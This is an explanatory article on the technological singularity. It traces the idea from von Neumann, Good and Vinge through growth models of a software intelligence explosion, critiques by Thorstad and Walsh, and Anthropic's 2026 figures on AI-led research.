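# The technological singularity and its knowledge-based alternatives

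## What "singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier models of human affairs stop working. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine designs a still better one, and machine intelligence ends up far ahead of human intellect. Other writers expect a transformation of similar size to come from knowledge itself, because knowledge accumulates, because it gets easier to find, because tools help people think, or because networks connect people and computers into one working system.

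"Singularity in information access" is a loose label for several of these knowledge-based proposals, not the name of an established theory. The most literal of them, the information-access singularity, would be a state in which nearly everyone can obtain nearly all relevant information immediately and at almost no cost. Writers have used "singularity" in at least nine senses, so whether this state counts as one depends on which sense is meant.

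### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word entered the subject through a long obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did much to found game theory and modern computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and of changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam was paraphrasing, gave no date for the conversation, and moved straight on to von Neumann's sense of humor. The sentence is about technology and ways of life, and does not mention thinking machines.

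Von Neumann's published worries from those years also concerned technology in general, and his argument did not depend on superhuman intelligence. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) divided the industrial revolution into cheaper energy, easier control of human actions, and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective, so the process fed on itself. But human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so the extra speed went mostly into operating over larger areas, through larger firms and states, and much less into doing the same things faster. This expansion could continue only until the areas reached the size of the earth. Von Neumann thought technology had nearly reached that limit. He expected the resulting crisis to outgrow all earlier patterns by 1980 and held that nobody could say what would follow.

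The British statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the idea of the singularity with his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea in print in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes both the piece and Vinge's later recollection. In *Omni* he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the center of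 a black hole, which nobody can see into. His immediate complaint was that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back enough for readers to recognize the world.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It defined the event as the point at which people have to discard their existing models because "a new reality rules". Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, Vinge reasoned, progress will be much faster and will include making still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared this to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands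 of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave two reasons for using the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Both analogies concern the failure of a description, and neither requires any quantity to be infinite.

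### Where Vinge drew the line

Vinge knew of von Neumann's remark but thought it referred to ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential part of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge took that picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* forecast an end of progress, and sketched how it might come about. Chips get more complex, nobody manages to automate their design, and hardware improvement levels off some time in the early 2000s. People are left with very powerful machines that they cannot improve any further. This would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. Vinge noted that Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as a development that would be enough to overturn the forecast. In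 the 2005 talk, Vinge offered a half-joking law for the same failure, which says that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Under that law, each tenfold improvement in hardware makes software more effective by the same fixed amount.

Most of the knowledge-based proposals don't meet Vinge's definition of a singularity unless they produce a superhuman mind. It is less clear how far to rely on this distinction, because Vinge made it in a parenthesis, with a reference to Stent and no argument that human institutions could not get better at absorbing what they produce. He also accepted that access to information could change a society a great deal without what he would call a singularity. In Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), one hopeful scenario rests on how quickly people who have hope, information and communication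 start to act more wisely than their elites, and on the internet's power to strengthen that tendency.

### The routes Vinge listed

Vinge's line requires a superhuman mind and leaves open what the mind is made of. The 1993 paper already gave four routes to one. Networked devices appeared there only in an aside, about human artifacts as a whole seeming to wake up, and had become a separate route by the 2005 talk. When Vinge returned to the subject in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, he had five scenarios, which Gizmodo reprinted:

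- Artificial intelligence: researchers create a superhuman intellect in computers.
- Intelligence amplification (IA): interfaces between people and computers become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biomedicine: scientists improve the working of the brain directly.
- The internet: humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
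- "Digital Gaia": the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects reaches the same level.

Intelligence amplification and the internet both depend on knowledge and people's access to it. In 1993 Vinge argued that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information was already, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, and he thought the worldwide internet might reach the singularity first. The founding text of the machine-centered idea therefore also included most of the alternatives to it.

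By 2010 Vinge was describing the routes as concurrent and interacting. He counted their number among the strongest reasons to expect a singularity, because with so many projects under way, one of them ought to succeed. That inference is weaker than it looks because it works best when the routes can fail independently. The 1993 paper states that computers, networks and interfaces all depend in large part on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would have hurt three of the four original routes at once.

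### Nine meanings and three schools

Other writers used the word "singularity" to mean different things. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and observes that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several of them.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. | The inventor Ray Kurzweil; the futurist John Smart |
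| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of further technology. | The computer scientist Gary Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, and a strong feedback loop yields more intelligence still. | Good; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates an intellect greater than the human. | The Singularity Institute, a research group |
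| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or a superhuman intellect makes the future impossible to foresee from present knowledge. | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization, for example a higher level of control over existing parts. | The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin; the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis forces different dynamics. | The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West |
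| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow. | The Extropian FAQ, a futurist document; the forecaster Theodore Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time. | Few, if any |

Only C and D require an intellect above the human level. E and F allow one but don't require it, and the other five concern growth in technology, wealth or complexity, regardless of who produces it. H is unusual because it places the singularity at the start of a slowdown.

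Sandberg finds three main clusters in all this, which match the three schools of thought that Yudkowsky (2007) had distinguished. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school holds that new technology helps people develop further technology faster, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this view also claims that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely.

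The core claim of Vinge's school, the event horizon, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as nobody could know where a champion chess computer will move without playing as well as the computer does.

The intelligence-explosion school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its bolder members compare this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. They argue that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that physical limits won't stop the process until it has produced superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

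Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another and that only their strong claims conflict, though he is often cited as having shown that the schools themselves are incompatible. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, because the forecaster claims to know what happens after greater minds have taken over. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because those minds would do their research at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve.

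Yudkowsky also required a thesis about the singularity to have premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. He dismissed the inflexion point because it only names a moment on a curve, and nothing follows from the name. The requirement is useful well beyond these three schools. For example, "nearly everyone can find nearly everything" does not meet it until somebody explains what it would cause.

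Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who directed a long study of the debate, sought a definition that would unite the different meanings. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He distinguished accounts in which the superintelligence is artificial from those in which it belongs to technologically amplified humans, and said that mixing up the two had caused endless confusion. His definition fits Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, but not the oldest source, von Neumann's remark. Eden treats that remark as the canonical statement of discontinuity, yet it doesn't mention superintelligence, so it would not describe a singularity under his definition. A definition like this can settle how the word is used, but whether easier access to knowledge or better networks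 could transform human affairs is a question about causes.

The word remains ambiguous in business and politics. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects a year of announcements. Elon Musk declared in January that the singularity had arrived, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in July. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1, while conceding that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its foothills. Stripe's evidence was that incorporations through one of its services had more than doubled and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. Such figures are relevant to accelerating change (A in Sandberg's list) but hardly to an intelligence explosion.

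In July, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions himself and found that none applied. People can still switch the systems off, they have not merged with computers, and no machine surpasses the best human at everything, as Good had required. Three months later, Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, did define the term. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, described the singularity as a period in which AI speeds up all of science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. He pointed to AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and to viruses that researchers had designed with AI. Clark and Marcus can agree on nearly every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived,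 because Clark means the early part of an acceleration and Marcus means a superintelligence that already exists.

Vinge allowed for this kind of dispute in 2005, when he distinguished between hard and soft takeoffs. A hard takeoff would happen without obvious warning and take perhaps less than 100 hours. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might keep debating when it began and ended.

### Growth that feeds on itself

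Most of these meanings involve something that grows faster because there is already more of it. One equation covers the main cases:

dX/dt = gX^p

Here X is the amount of whatever is growing, dX/dt is how fast it is growing at a given moment, and g is a constant that sets the general pace. The feedback exponent, p, determines how strongly the size of X speeds its own growth. (Sandberg writes φ for p in the same equation.) Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 per year.

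| Years passed | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 0 there is no feedback. X gains 0.02 every year however large it is, and after 50 years it has doubled. With p = 1, X gains 2% of its current size each year. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, and X doubles about every 35 years as long as the equation holds.

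With p = 2, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever X doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Any p above 1 also produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. When X starts at 1, the singularity occurs after 1/(g(p − 1)) years, which is 100 years at p = 1.5 and 500 years at p = 1.1. For p between 0 and 1, X keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 0.5, X reaches 2.25 after 50 years, and its growth rate has fallen from 2% to about 1.3%.

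The first row of the table shows that after ten years the three cases differ by about 4%, which is less than the measurement error in many historical series. A short record of growth is therefore poor evidence about p, even though p determines the later course of growth.

The infinite value in the last row means that the equation must have stopped describing its subject some time before year 50, since no quantity of people, machines or discoveries can be infinite. By then, something the equation leaves out, such as land, energy or the time an experiment takes, will have begun to limit growth. For example, several researchers fitted world population to a p = 2 curve, which becomes infinite at a definite date. The fit looked good, but Sandberg reports that the actual population has fallen below the curve since 1970.

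It would also be wrong to reject a model because it contains an infinity. Sandberg describes growth theorists who did roughly that by requiring that knowledge never become infinite at a finite future date and never be zero at a finite past date. Only p = exactly 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg replied that a model doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists treat these as the limits of the theory's range and keep using it everywhere else. On this view, a finite-time singularity in a growth model implies that the growth regime must change before that date. The new regime might be a slowdown, a collapse, or a different kind of growth, and the singularity doesn't indicate which.

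Any proposed mechanism for a singularity raises four questions. The first is what grows. It has to be a definite quantity, since the number of published papers can double while useful knowledge barely increases. The second is what feeds back into that growth and how strongly, since exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to very different outcomes. The third is what is scarce, and so limits the pace once the feedback loop runs fast. The fourth is whether the mechanism needs a superhuman mind at any stage, as Vinge insisted it does.

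Von Neumann's 1955 essay describes growth in energy, control and communication, each of which makes the others more effective. Room on the earth is scarce, and the process requires only ordinary human minds. In Good's argument, machine intelligence grows as machines design better machines, and a superhuman mind is central to the argument. His famous passage on the intelligence explosion does not mention any scarce resource.

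## Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He expected the first such machine to require a better understanding of the human brain, and much of his essay presents a theory of how brains store meaning. He believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

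The argument has a gap just before its conclusion. The machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, but an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design one better than itself, and then a successor that can do the same.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed that people would build the first machine that is better than any human at designing machines. Human designers would therefore be capable of designing that machine. Because the machine is a better designer than they are, it could design something beyond their ability, and so something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

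Chalmers used three labels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has one premise for each step:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

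All three hold only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. He argued that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires that people reach AI by a method they can easily extend. Programs and learning algorithms usually qualify. Human reproduction doesn't, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation doesn't qualify on its own either, because improving it only makes the copy more accurate.

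The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, machines can keep designing better machines forever while intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

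If every generation of machines takes equally long to design and improves on the last by the same proportion, growth is exponential (p = 1 in the growth equation). Chalmers got a singularity in finite time only by adding a separate "speed explosion". If each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design the next, and the next runs twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. He accepted that physics would stop this process, but his argument required only enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he thought it unlikely that human brains were close to the physical limits.

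Chalmers also gave a version of the argument for people who doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. It requires one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science, that rises with it. An explosion in programming ability would then bring an explosion in scientific ability. Chalmers thought it far from obvious that wisdom or happiness would rise too. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, since people or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next generation.

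### Faster thinking and better thinking

The speed explosion is easier to believe in than the intelligence explosion, because engineers know how to make computers faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012), a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, asked what speed alone would achieve. He imagined a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice no change, but an outside observer would see them accelerate until their behavior was incomprehensible, and might eventually see only noise. Computing speed would have exploded, but it's unclear who would have experienced an intelligence explosion.

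The result is different if only the thinker or only the surroundings speed up. A thinker who speeds up alone can reflect longer on each observation but gets less new information per hour of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the thinker has more information for each decision but less time to reason about it. Either change can improve decisions up to a point. Hutter considered the extreme case of instant access to all information, like a much faster internet, and expected that a thinker with finite computing power could use or even search only a limited amount of it. On this account, processing would soon become the scarce resource in an information-access singularity.

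Hutter's other worry was that intelligence might have a ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has an optimal strategy, and a player who has mastered it can improve only by moving faster. Chess also has one, though finding it by exhaustive search would take more computation than anyone could carry out. Hutter and a colleague had proposed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its average success across all possible environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, gets the top score. Hutter doubted that people were close to the top of this scale but could not rule it out.

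Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made the point about speed more bluntly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Adapting an image from Vinge, he wrote that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to inferring superintelligence from faster chips alone, but it has less force against Chalmers, who treated speed and intelligence as separate from the start.

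Hutter also thought that an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Much of the current debate is about that case.

### When software does the research

New chips need factories that take years to build, but a better algorithm can go into use almost at once on existing machines. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the hardware stayed fixed. They wrote for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

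They began with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Efficiency in the toy model then becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

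Software returns, r, express this in one number: how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is software efficiency and R is all the research done so far, both starting at 1, then

A = R^r

Once AI systems do all the research, its speed rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Combining the two relations gives dA/dt proportional to A^(2 − 1/r), so the feedback exponent is p = 2 − 1/r. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

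| r | p | Months for each doubling | Efficiency after 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96, ... | 4.4 times the start |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, ... | about 11 times the start |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, ... | infinite |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and all of them together take about 41 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so growth is only linear even with full automation, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find by just enough to cancel out the effect of the extra researchers.

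A low r can still allow fast progress for a while. If the first doubling took one month, r = 0.7 would give a roughly 30-fold gain in a little under a year before progress slowed. Eth and Davidson guessed that this was in the same range as the yearly gains AI was already making from better software and more hardware combined.

The automated workforce could be very large from the beginning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. They equated a researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, so this output would match the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system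 needs no more computing than present ones, but the first such systems might need far more for each hour of work.

Software is one of three loops that Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish in their work at Forethought. In the second, AI systems design better chips, and in the third, they and the robots they control produce more chips. Both are slower than the software loop because they require manufacturing chips and building plants, but they may also be stronger. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Eth and Davidson warned that both figures may be too high because they include gains that came from practice and mass production rather than research. More chips would also relieve the shortage of computing power that might stall the software loop.

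### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
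| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition, as the field closest to frontier AI. Its 90% range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row compares 28% annual improvement in a typical algorithm with about 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They asked readers to be especially skeptical of that row.

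Eth and Davidson's best guess from these figures was 1 to 4. They raised the estimates, perhaps by up to a factor of two, for techniques applied after a model's main training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. These adjustments are judgment calls, and the final range includes values both below and above 1. They therefore put the probability of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware between 30% and 60%.

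Newer estimates are a little more favorable to an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill, later in 2025, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the 2026 paper, so its reading of the evidence isn't an independent check on theirs.

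Chan and colleagues also calculated how quickly progress would accelerate. In their equation, λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months.

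The weak spot in this calculation is its λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much progress. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ were exactly 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but two fields with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates if their λ differs.

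A bigger uncertainty is whether researchers can make progress without more computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) represents this with σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. A software-only explosion looks possible if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on useful research effort, no matter how many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require existing software to make further progress so much easier that even a constant human staff would have set one off.

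According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Some algorithms work only at large scale, so small tests can mislead. But OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Even a good estimate of r from the past decade could be too high if the number of chips stopped growing.

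### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence and disputed only the growth that is supposed to follow. Walsh took a similar position in 2016. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but built largely by people and without runaway growth.

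The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argued that such claims need unusually good evidence, and found little. The estimates of r are the right kind of evidence, but they are not yet strong enough to support such a conclusion. The hypothesis may not need growth as extreme as Bostrom's, though. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, software efficiency would grow a thousandfold in under four years without any acceleration in growth.

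Thorstad and Walsh both emphasized diminishing returns. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. His main example was Moore's law, which chip makers sustained between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

Research productivity has fallen, but r already accounts for this. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. Those 25 doublings took only a little over four doublings of yearly research effort, if effort rose roughly as much as productivity fell. That would put r at around 6, although the periods don't quite match and the effort is yearly rather than cumulative. Chip research still didn't explode, because people were doing it and their number didn't grow along with the number of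 transistors. An explosion is therefore possible even when research productivity is falling, provided that the product does the research and r is above 1.

All that remains of the objection is doubt about how long r would stay there. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer when an average person's would have led to little. Thorstad replied that this is one point on a curve, from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He added that Chalmers had switched from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but designed no computers. The first reply also applies to the estimates of r, because a value measured over ten years of image recognition can't show what r will be after another ten or twenty doublings.

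Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but the dispute is about how much room for improvement remains before it drops below 1. They argue that there is a lot. By their rough figures, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while companies were already training AI systems with nearly 10^26. A system that needs a hundred times as much computation to learn what a person learns can presumably get more efficient. If the estimate for the brain is right, this comparison supports an efficiency gain of a couple of orders of magnitude, but it is little evidence of whether larger gains are possible.

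Walsh's "meta-intelligence" objection was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. He noted that deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but the resulting systems had contributed nothing to deep learning, and people had done all of that work. This was a fair description of 2016, but it no longer holds. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, and that in one case they found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. The distinction still matters, because systems may be much better at coding an experiment than at choosing which one to run.

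Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. In AI research, that last tenth could be experiments, data, tasks that are hard to automate, or the training of new models, which can take three months or more.

Eth and Davidson argue that training time would delay an intelligence explosion but need not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. That part of the gain would then not be available to improve the models. Some tasks may also resist automation, and Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes this bottleneck if it advances quickly enough in both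 software and hardware. Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but biology has no equally fast way to check them.

Physical constraints apply mainly to the chip loops. Thorstad pointed to transistors only about ten atoms across, circuits that overheat, and semiconductor plants that cost billions. A software loop avoids most of these constraints by using existing chips, but their speed and what they can compute still limit it. Walsh added that some problems are undecidable and others require computation that grows too fast for any computer. These limits are certain, and they apply to people too. They would rule out superintelligence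 only if they lay close to the human level, and Walsh saw no reason to suppose that they do.

Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a special threshold. The r model doesn't depend on such a threshold. Its loop closes when machines can do all the tasks in AI research, which might happen before or after they match people at everything else.

Those replying to the objections concede most to the complaint that measures of intelligence are vague. Walsh observed that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad pointed to chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power had produced at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which few people would accept.

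Eth and Davidson avoided the problem by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies. This makes the loop well defined, but it also means that a thousandfold gain in "software" is a thousandfold gain in research labor, which doesn't guarantee a mind a thousand times better at anything. Hutter had doubted that larger groups reliably make more intelligent decisions. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how a single measure should weigh efficiency against new capabilities. The r model can therefore predict that AI research will accelerate without predicting how intelligent the resulting AI will be.

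### What Anthropic has measured

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It defined recursive self-improvement as the point at which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said, "We are not there yet." According to company figures given by Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

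Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate, published in September, that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's overall AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Work counted as led by Claude when the model completed it autonomously and people supervised only at a high level. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate how much work the company's systems did. Modest rating errors could not explain such a steep rise, but the exact level is less reliable than a count of hours or lines of code.

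The 26% is a share of work, so it describes who does the research at a given moment. It is not a value of r, which describes how much better the software gets when cumulative research doubles, whoever does it. A company whose AI does all the research could still have an r of 0.5, in which case each doubling of its software efficiency would take twice as long as the last. To estimate r, Anthropic would need records of its total research effort and its software efficiency over the same several years. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring related figures from companies, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

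The share also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger if people spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, or smaller if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, called such shares nearly useless because having AI changes what work a company does.

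Anthropic's statements about speed are more modest than its figures for shares. Citing the company's August risk report, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's AI research significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast.

Making staff more productive also speeds up progress by a smaller factor, and estimates of how much smaller vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain if employees really were four times as productive. Its author guessed that speeding up labor fivefold would be enough. Much of the disagreement over how close an intelligence explosion is comes from differing estimates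 of how productivity translates into progress, which nobody has measured well.

To test judgment instead of volume, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice was as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison bears directly on Walsh's distinction between doing a task and knowing how to make progress, but two results five months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

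Measures of overall progress don't yet show a loop either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic's series begins, and linked it to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. AI progress can speed up considerably while people still do nearly all the research, so a future acceleration would not by itself prove that machines had caused it.

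### The declarations of 2026

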